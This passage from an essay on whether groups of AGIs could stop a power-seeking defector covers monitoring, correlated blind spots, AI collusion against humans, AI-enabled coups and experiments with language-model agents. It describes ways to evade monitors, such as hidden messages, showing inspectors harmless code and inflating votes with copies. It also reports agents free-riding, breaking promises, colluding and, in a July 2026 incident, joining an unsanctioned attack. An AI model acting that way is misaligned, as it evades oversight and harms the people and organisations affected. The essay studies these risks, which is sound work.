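Dai also saw a disadvantage for AIs that let people shut them down or change them, since they seemingly couldn't merge with AIs that don't. The AIs easiest for people to control might therefore be the worst at cooperating with other AIs, and lose out to them.

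It is unclear how soon any of this could happen. Today's AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training, and they have no written utility functions to combine. AGIs may spend a long time bargaining much as companies do. Even if they could enforce any agreement perfectly, they would still have to agree on the terms, and each could threaten to do damage unless it got a larger share.

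### Faster messages and false ones

In the global game, people failed to overthrow the regime because they mistrusted one another, even though nearly all of them had good reason to think it was beatable. AGIs could pool their estimates of a defector's strength within seconds, and each could confirm that all the others had received the result.

But a defector and its allies could send false estimates. In 1982 the computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease studied how the loyal members of a group can agree on a plan when the rest are traitors. If messages carry no proof of who wrote them, the loyal members can be sure of agreeing only if fewer than a third of the group are traitors. Suppose Ben tells Ana to attack, and a third AGI, Carla, tells Ana that Ben said to wait. Ana can't tell whether Carla is lying or Ben told them different things.

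Digital signatures solve this problem. If Carla can show Ana an order to wait that Ben signed, Ana knows that Ben sent two contradictory orders. If Carla can't, Ana has no reason to believe her. But a signature proves only who sent a message, not that the message is true or that nobody has taken control of the sender.

Votes are harder to protect, because software is easy to copy. If 10,000 AGIs vote on whether to stop a defector and the defector adds 15,000 copies of itself to the electorate, it can win even if every other voter opposes it. The AGIs would need a way to limit who can vote, and whoever keeps the electoral roll would have a lot of power.

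### Minds that others can read

Kuran's theory of hidden opposition assumes that people can keep their opinions to themselves. If AGIs could read one another's goals, a defector couldn't pretend to respect the rules, and those willing to defend the rules wouldn't need to guess who else was willing.

Researchers can interpret only part of what happens inside current neural networks. An AGI built the same way might hide its aims from other AGIs as well as from people. It could also show inspectors harmless code while running something else, so they would have to examine the computers too.

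Openness would also help a defector if it could read the others' minds but they couldn't read its own. An autocrat can sometimes silence a whole group by jailing the one person who would speak out alone. A human ruler has to guess who she is, but a ruler who could read his opponents' minds would know before she spoke.

### Watching every step

People overlook gradual takeovers partly because they have other things to do. AGIs could examine every new rule and every transfer of money or computing power without getting tired. AI systems may also be easier to monitor than people. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026), from Forethought, an institute that researches advanced AI, points out that these systems reason in writing and automatically leave records, which other AI systems can check for suspicious behaviour.

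But constant monitoring produces false alarms. Suppose one step in a thousand is part of a takeover, and a monitor flags 99 per cent of these steps but also 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of a million steps, it would flag 990 dangerous ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be real. AGIs that acted on every alarm would spend most of their effort punishing the innocent, but waiting for more evidence would give a defector time to continue.

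Better monitoring also can't establish the purpose of a step. Kaczyński's replacement of Polish judges was public, and people still disagreed about his motives. AGIs would have an advantage if they could make a binding agreement in advance to stop the first step that crossed a particular line. An AGI that looked ahead wouldn't make Ana's mistake of judging each of the six small steps separately.

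### Many copies with one blind spot

Many AGIs are a good safeguard only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose each AGI misses 10 per cent of takeover attempts. The table shows how often an attempt gets past all of them, assuming copies of one design fail together and different designs fail independently.

| AGIs keeping watch | Chance that all of them miss an attempt |
|---|---|
| One | 10% |
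| 100 copies of one design | 10% |
| 50 copies each of two designs | 1% |
| 20 copies each of five designs | 0.001% |
| 100 different designs | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ |

A hundred copies of one AGI are no better than a single copy at noticing danger. Different designs probably wouldn't be fully independent either, because companies train their systems on much of the same text with similar methods. If 2 per cent of attempts exploit a weakness that every design shares, adding designs can't bring the failure rate below 2 per cent.

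A defector may know the weaknesses of the AGIs watching it. If it is a copy of them, it can test a plan by asking whether it would notice the plan in their place. Someone who tampered with a software update could also change the goals of every copy on the same day, whereas a human conspirator has to win people over one at a time.

Copies can coordinate against a threat more easily than a varied population can. When one copy recognises the threat, it can infer that the others will recognise it too and react the same way, so they hardly need to communicate. People designing a population of AGIs would therefore face a trade-off, since making the AGIs more different would reduce their shared blind spots but also make them less able to predict one another.

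### An agent that grows too fast

Even a group that notices the danger can be too slow. *The polarity problem* says one might expect a single AGI to dominate if it gains power quickly compared with the time before the next one appears, but considers this too vague because it doesn't specify which other factors matter or how much.

How long the other AGIs have to stop a defector depends heavily on growth rates. Suppose that together they are 100 times as powerful as the defector, and that their power doubles every six months. If the defector's power doubles every month, it overtakes them after about eight months. If its power doubles every week, this takes about seven weeks. Both figures assume that the defector's growth never slows, although it might run short of chips or electricity.

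The others could attack early, while they are still far stronger, but they would have the same reason to attack an AGI that was growing quickly and meant no harm. Goldstein explains this as a commitment problem, in which the others have little reason to believe an agent's promise to keep today's bargain if it expects to be much stronger next year, because it will soon be able to demand a better one. He is writing about humans and AIs, but the reasoning applies equally well among AIs.

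### Alliances against humans

If AGIs could cooperate well enough to stop a defector, they could also cooperate against people. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* criticises the idea that people could stay safe by playing hostile AGIs off against one another. It considers several AGIs whose goals conflict with one another's and with ours. They could inspect one another's code and agree to build a successor that gives some weight to the goals of each. They might also reason so similarly that each could predict the others without communicating, or they could hide messages in ordinary text. People couldn't join the agreement, because they wouldn't know how to state their values precisely or check whether the successor shared them.

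The essay's main argument, which doesn't depend on any of these techniques, is that powerful groups often hate each other and still combine to exploit a weaker one, because they negotiate with each other far more often than with their victims. In the essay's example, a tribe offers to help one of two rival colonial powers against the other. The rivals meet constantly, so each learns of the offer and can propose something better. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments similarly agreed on rules for claiming African territory without inviting any African rulers.

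Rewards for informers might break up such an alliance. Suppose ten AGIs would each get 10 per cent of the world's resources if their plot succeeded, and it succeeds unless one of them reports it. People offer 1 per cent to any AGI that does. An AGI gains by keeping quiet if it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that all nine others will too, which means each must be at least 77 per cent likely to stay silent. Raising the reward to 5 per cent raises that threshold to about 93 per cent. Large rewards therefore help, but not if the AGIs can read one another's code and be almost certain that the others will stay silent.

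One reader of the essay objected that AGIs with bad goals have little in common. He argued that AGIs that care at least partly about people would be natural allies, as the democracies were in the Second World War, and that the others might then form a rival coalition. This is a strong objection if some of the AGIs do care about people, but the essay assumes that none do.

Conspirators also have reason to doubt one another. An AGI that is already lying to people and breaking their laws has shown that it will break promises when it suits it, and revolutionaries have often turned on each other after winning. The engineer Eric Drexler has suggested making collusion harder by using AI systems of different designs, having them criticise one another's work, telling each only what its task requires and erasing its memory between tasks. Any one critic could then expose a deception. These precautions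 cost money, though, and a company racing its competitors may skip them.

People might instead hope that the rules AGIs make for themselves would also protect humans. The economist Robin Hanson compared humans in a world of far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country. They would have few skills to offer but could live comfortably if the robots respected property and applied the same law to humans as to one another. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replied that AIs able to merge their goals would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so no shared law would exist to protect anyone else.

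### AGIs with human-like drives

The arguments about alliances mostly concern agents that care only about results. Human-like AGIs might behave better, because people also care what others think of them and what kind of person they are.

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give AGIs safe motives, considers this question in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (8 July 2026). He imagines an AGI that learns as the human brain does and whose programmers choose its innate drives. They might copy a human drive he calls Approval Reward. He explains in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that this drive is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. If Zoe seems to feel good, the person with her feels good too, so he comes to want her to like him and what he does. In Byrnes's theory, this grows into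 pride in being someone others would admire.

Byrnes examines whether such motives would survive in an AGI far more powerful than everyone else by writing a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. The pessimist argues that a superintelligent AGI could think of lies nobody would catch, so shame wouldn't restrain it. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into admiring it. The pessimist concludes that the wish for approval produces cooperation only among agents of comparable power, who can catch and shame each other.

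The optimist replies that people also try to live up to the standards of someone who can't reward them, such as Jesus or a cartoon character. Nobody can win a cartoon character's approval by brainwashing it. The pessimist answers that people tend to go wrong when they have no social contact or hold unchecked power over others. The optimist counters with Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about three decades and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Lee is a doubtful example because he never had absolute power, as the optimist admits, and because he sued his opponents for defamation.

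The optimist's better argument is based on Byrnes's fear of being caught lying. Byrnes worries about this even when the other person wouldn't much mind the lie, yet he is hardly bothered by annoying people with his disagreement when he is confident he is right. His honesty therefore seems to depend more on pride in being honest than on what others will think of him. This is one man's account of his own motives, and he has never had the power the dialogue is about.

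Byrnes concludes that motives based on pride in one's virtues can survive extreme differences in power, but whether they do depends largely on where the pride comes from. An AGI that seeks a particular person's approval may learn to seem honest, because seeming honest earns that approval. Byrnes would rather start with a strong dislike of being confused, which he thinks could develop into pride in finding and sharing the truth, though he is still unsure how. His favourite plan is to build such an AGI to advise people about the dangers of more powerful systems. He expects the plan to fail but thinks the alternatives are worse.

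Byrnes also doesn't rely on other AGIs to restrain a powerful one, because he mostly expects a single superintelligent system to dominate. When a reader suggested that a good AGI could deter a bad one by being able to survive an attack and strike back, Byrnes replied that it would have to do some frightening things first. It would probably need to control most of the world's computing power, defend it without relying on human infrastructure, and improve itself as much as possible. An AGI strong enough to protect everyone else would then be too strong for anyone to remove.

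If several human-like AGIs did remain about equally powerful, copying human drives could also give them people's reluctance to speak out. In Kuran's model, people weigh reputation against integrity, which correspond roughly to the wish for approval and the pride that Byrnes describes. When the two counted equally, Ana criticised the government only once she expected 20 per cent of people to oppose it openly. She would speak out alone if integrity counted twice as much as reputation, but would wait for 35 per cent if the weights were reversed. AGIs that badly wanted one another's approval might therefore all keep quiet about a popular defector.

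*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* questions whether engineers need to copy human drives. It argues that an AI's motives could be quite alien as long as the AI behaves safely in every situation it actually encounters where it could go rogue. The essay acknowledges that this leaves some standard worries unanswered, such as an AI finding a harmful way to reach its goals that its principles allow.

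### A human autocrat with AI workers

The defector could also be a person. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power without the cooperation such groups have always needed. Soldiers can refuse to shoot and officials to draft decrees, but a leader with enough AI workers could replace both. He might openly make these systems loyal to himself, or someone might secretly build loyalty to a person or group into systems that appear to serve the public. A few people could also keep the most capable systems for their own use.

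Replacing security forces with obedient AI systems would remove the best-supported condition for successful resistance, the forces' refusal to shoot. Forethought cites the South Korean commanders who refused orders in 2024, and warns that once AI systems have replaced such people, nobody may be left to refuse an unlawful order or carry it out slowly. Ordinary methods of making AI safe don't solve this, because an AI that faithfully does what its user wants will also help a user stage a coup.

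Replacing people with copies of one AI system increases the danger that an unlawful order will be obeyed. Suppose the order has to pass through 20 officers, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing. All 20 will obey only 12 per cent of the time. If copies of one AI system hold all 20 posts and always decide alike, with the same 10 per cent chance of refusing, they will all obey 90 per cent of the time.

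The leader might not keep the power he seized. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* points out that he would have to trust his AI systems during the coup and couldn't easily use people to control them. If the systems secretly had other goals, they could take power from him. Dictators have always had most to fear from insiders, and here the AI systems would be the insiders. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but if he went ahead, losing power to the AI systems would do little to help everyone else.

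A 2026 essay, *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, applies the argument to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, an AI model with strong hacking abilities. The essay suggests that such a model reduces the number of people needed for a targeted attack on a country's systems. Anthropic tried to limit the risk through Project Glasswing, which gave important organisations access first so they could strengthen their defences. The essay calls this a useful precedent but notes that it also let a few private actors decide who could use a strategically important technology.

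### Machines that refuse orders

If AI systems take over the jobs of soldiers and officials, their developers could train them to refuse illegal orders too. Forethought discusses *law-following AI*, which obeys the law even when instructed to break it. If the training worked, every copy would refuse an illegal order, and a plotter couldn't intimidate them as he might a lieutenant. A coup would then be very difficult because the copies all behave alike, which is also why they are dangerous if they obey a plotter.

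But somebody has to decide which laws these systems should follow and how they should judge doubtful cases. *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), an interview with Davidson, covers some downsides of making AI loyal to the law. The history of gradual takeovers suggests that one of the most serious is that an AI that strictly followed the law could assist a takeover carried out by legal means. It might have helped Fidesz to rewrite Hungary's constitution, or Hitler's cabinet to rule under the Enabling Act.

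Forethought also suggests a narrower rule, that AI systems must not help undermine the constitutional order. This rule might cover lawful steps too, but an AI would have to judge when a reform had gone too far, and voters and judges often disagree about that. An AI that refused too readily could obstruct an elected government with a mandate for change.

Anthropic has begun to write guidance of this kind into Claude's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. *Open problems with Claude’s constitution* observes that many parts of the document guard against the concentration of power. According to *Three ways to make Claude’s constitution better*, Claude may go no further than conscientious objection when it disagrees with Anthropic. The critique finds it extremely unclear what Claude should do if the people giving it orders have no legitimate authority.

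Any such training also protects the public only while the wrong people can't undo it. A president who wants a more obedient army has to replace its officers one at a time, and others may notice, whereas someone who controlled an AI system's training could make every copy obedient with a single update. Forethought's proposed safeguards include requiring several people to authorise the use of autonomous weapons and limiting how much autonomous force any one person can command.

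## How groups of present-day AI agents behave

Nobody can yet observe how a group of AGIs deals with a defector, but researchers have run many small experiments with *language models*, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A program sends the model the rules of a game and a record of play so far, then carries out the move in the model's reply. A model playing this way is called an *agent*, and all the agents in a group may be copies of one model.

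### Contributing and punishing

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had groups of seven agents play 15 rounds of a public-goods game. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pool. The pool grew by 60 per cent, and the group split it equally. If all seven gave everything, each got back 32 tokens. But an agent got back less than a quarter of each token it gave, so it earned the most by giving nothing.

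Before contributing, each agent chose between a group without sanctions and a group whose members could reward or punish one another. Members of the second group received another 20 tokens for this purpose. Each token they spent either gave another member one token or took three away.

The table compares some of the models with people in a similar experiment that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach published in 2006. The last four rows show *reasoning models*, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before answering.

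| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share of choices to give 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | Near zero by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high setting | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium setting | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

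Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to more cooperation. In one round, o1-mini justified contributing nothing with the classic free-rider's argument that this maximised its own payoff when nobody could punish it. But the reasoning models differed widely. At o3-mini's medium setting, agents always contributed more than 5 tokens and always chose the group with sanctions. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini's high setting come from only one game each.

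People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. The agents had far more power to punish than they used. In a single round, six agents could have taken 360 tokens from the seventh but given it only 120. Rewards may be enough to keep willing contributors together, but they are unlikely to stop an agent that expects to gain much more by seizing power.

Other experiments give mixed results on whether the power to punish makes agents contribute more. In a single run in *Bias Cascade* (2026), agents that could punish one another eventually contributed 56 per cent of what they had, and sustained this without punishing anyone again. Without the option to punish, contributions fell from 46 per cent to nothing in five rounds. But *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), which repeated a human study with models of several sizes, found that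 the option to punish slightly lowered contributions.

The agents in that study also showed almost no sign of retaliating against those that had punished them, which human free-riders sometimes do. That would make punishment safer for the majority, but an agent trying to take power might well be an exception.

Promises might help if agents kept them. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models easily break public promises when it serves their interests. In one of its games, players share a lake where the fish stock collapses if they catch too much. Each player's stated goal is to maximise its own final payout, so an agent that broke a promise to do so was also following its instructions. The result is better evidence that promises need enforcement than that the models are dishonest by nature.

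### Sharing something scarce

A revolt succeeds when enough people do the same thing, but people competing for something scarce do better if they don't all seek it at once. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied this kind of competition using seven agents built on very small language models. In each of 500 rounds, every agent either tried to use a resource or held back. The resource had room for only a limited number of agents, from one to six, but the agents didn't know there was a limit. If the number that tried was within the limit, those agents gained a point and the others lost one. If too many tried, those that held back gained the point instead.

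Groups that combined different models with learning overloaded the resource more often than a simple baseline did when the resource had room for fewer than four agents, but the same features made overloads rare when there was room for four or more. With room for only one agent, the most elaborate group overloaded the resource in 91.5 per cent of rounds, although some of its members won 84 per cent of the time.

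The baseline was hard to beat. It was calculated without language models, by assuming that each agent flips a coin weighted so that average demand equals the limit. With seven agents and room for one, this produces an overload only about 26 per cent of the time. Johnson's program supplied the rule by which agents formed factions, and he leaves open whether they would form them without it.

The models were far weaker than those in ordinary chatbots. But Johnson reports that when Mori and colleagues tried the game with GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the larger and more capable models did worse. A group of AGIs could face a similar problem if only a few of them were needed to stop a defector and they had to decide separately which ones should act.

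### Games of attack and revolt

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tested agents in a game somewhat like a struggle for power. In each round, agents chose to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. Playing with three agents instead of two raised the probability of war by 16 percentage points. When the agents knew which round would be the last, every game ended in an attack.

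Some agents in this game justified striking first as a precaution, and AGIs might do the same against a fast-growing rival. But the agents had no shared rules to defend, so their behavior is better evidence about mistrust between rivals than about how a majority would treat a defector.

No one seems to have published results from a game in which language models decide whether to join a revolt against a regime. *YuLan-OneSim* (2025), a paper on a program for simulating societies, describes a scenario called "Rebellion" in which citizens weigh their grievances and a government decides how to repress them.

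The game closest to this problem is in *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026). Agents choose one after another between a safe option and a joint project that succeeds only if enough of them join. Some of the agents are corrupt. An agent that joins a failed project does worst, much as Ana does when she protests alone. But an agent that doesn't join gets no share of a success, so the game leaves out free-riding.

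Older models coordinated poorly even in pairs. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did well in two-player games that rewarded self-interest but worse in games that required coordination. Those models are too old to be a good guide to how current ones would behave.

### Following the majority

A majority can't check a defector if its members abandon correct judgments whenever others disagree. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 open-weight models. When all its peers gave the same wrong answer, a model abandoned its own correct answer on an average of 23 per cent of multiple-choice questions and 71 per cent of open-ended ones. Making models more resistant to peer pressure is an imperfect remedy, because it also makes them less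 likely to accept a correction when their peers are right.

In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), one agent faced six others and conformed much more when all six agreed than when one dissented. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that the effect of a dissenter depended on the model's size. It placed each of 12 models among seven peers and varied how many peers sided with the model against a wrong answer. The table shows how often the models went along with the wrong answer.

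| Allies among the seven peers | Small models | Medium models | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

Large models became less likely to conform with each additional ally. Small and medium ones hardly changed until their allies were close to a majority, so a single dissenter would lead few others in a group of them to dissent. However, only two of the models were small, and size doesn't always predict conformity. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), a version of the Qwen model with 27 billion *parameters* (the numbers that training adjusts) conformed to the majority 39 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for a version with 4 billion.

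*Silent Dissent* also tested for something like Kuran's hidden preferences by measuring how strongly a model's internal activity still represented its original premise after it had given in, compared with copies of the model whose peers had agreed with them. The smaller Qwen model represented the premise slightly more strongly than its copies did. A Llama model, which gave in 90 per cent of the time, represented it only 6 per cent as strongly as its copies did on one setting of the measure and 34 per cent as strongly on another.

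These readings suggest that some agents publicly agree while still representing a different view internally. But in Llama, merely mentioning an alternative weakened the internal representation of the original premise about as much as giving in did, so Llama's low score doesn't prove that its internal view had changed. The premises were also matters of fact, and the agents faced no threat from police.

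A committed minority can change a group's habits as well as its answers. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 agents (48 for one model) play a naming game similar to Centola's. Once a group had agreed on a name, they added agents that always used a different one, and a large enough minority overturned the agreement.

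Even without a committed minority, the groups developed stronger preferences for particular names than their members had individually. Testing each agent alone could therefore miss a problem that appears only in a group. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) likewise argues that making each agent behave safely in isolation doesn't guarantee that a population of them will.

### Objecting to misconduct

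*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) put agents in teams with a peer that cheated, then checked whether the agents' final reports mentioned it. Among agents told to expect an auditor, 31 per cent mentioned the cheating, compared with 29 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The choice of model mattered much more. Anthropic's Claude models reported the cheating in 87 to 97 per cent of cases, and the other models in 0 to 20 per cent. This is encouraging evidence that some agents will expose a peer. But they were writing a report anyway, and the peer had no power to punish them for what they wrote.

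Agents that help each other break one rule may still refuse to break others. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studied GPT-6-Luna agents that had begun colluding when they checked each other's work. When warned that a partner's work might be wrong, they accepted it in only 2 of 27 cases, and they didn't lie for their partners. The researchers describe these tests as exploratory and used only one model.

In a real incident in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an unsanctioned attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found one agent that declined outright to take part (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Another vetoed a proposal to email an outsider, although METR thinks it probably joined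 the attack itself. Three to six agents wrote in their reasoning about possibly alerting people, but none did so.

Most of the remaining 500 agents don't appear to have objected. Of the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and one justified continuing partly on the grounds that its peers were doing it. METR used AI agents to search the very long records, so it may have missed some objections.

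METR did not notice any free-riding, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. The agents had largely overcome the problem that Olson described, but they used their cooperation to break the rules.

A few of the agents that considered reporting the misconduct saw no easy way to do so. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that machine whistleblowing needs an authorised channel for reports and an institution that monitors whether agents follow the rules. These might have helped those few, but hardly any of the others had considered telling a human.

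### How far the results carry over to AGIs

Most of these games have very small stakes, because the tokens an agent can lose have no use after the game. An AGI that resisted a defector might risk being shut down or altered. That could make it more cautious than the agents in the games, or it could make it resist harder because it had more to lose.

Language models were probably also trained on many descriptions of public-goods games, including how economists expect selfish players to behave. An agent that gives nothing may be repeating a textbook answer, so its choice may not show what it would do elsewhere. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found broadly the same behaviour when they tested Llama and o1-mini on a story-based version of their game, which makes the results more convincing but doesn't rule out this explanation.

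Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a game between seven of them gives much less evidence about AI systems in general than a game between seven different models would. The Hugging Face incident had the same limitation on a larger scale, since about 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model. This may help explain why so few objected, and a group of many different models might have behaved differently.

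Developers also replace models quickly. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their games between January and March 2025, so their finding that some reasoning models free-ride may not apply to later ones. The large differences between models are probably a better guide to future systems than any one model's score. If one model reports a cheating peer nine times out of ten and another never does, AGIs might also differ widely in how readily they oppose a defector, depending on how their developers trained them.
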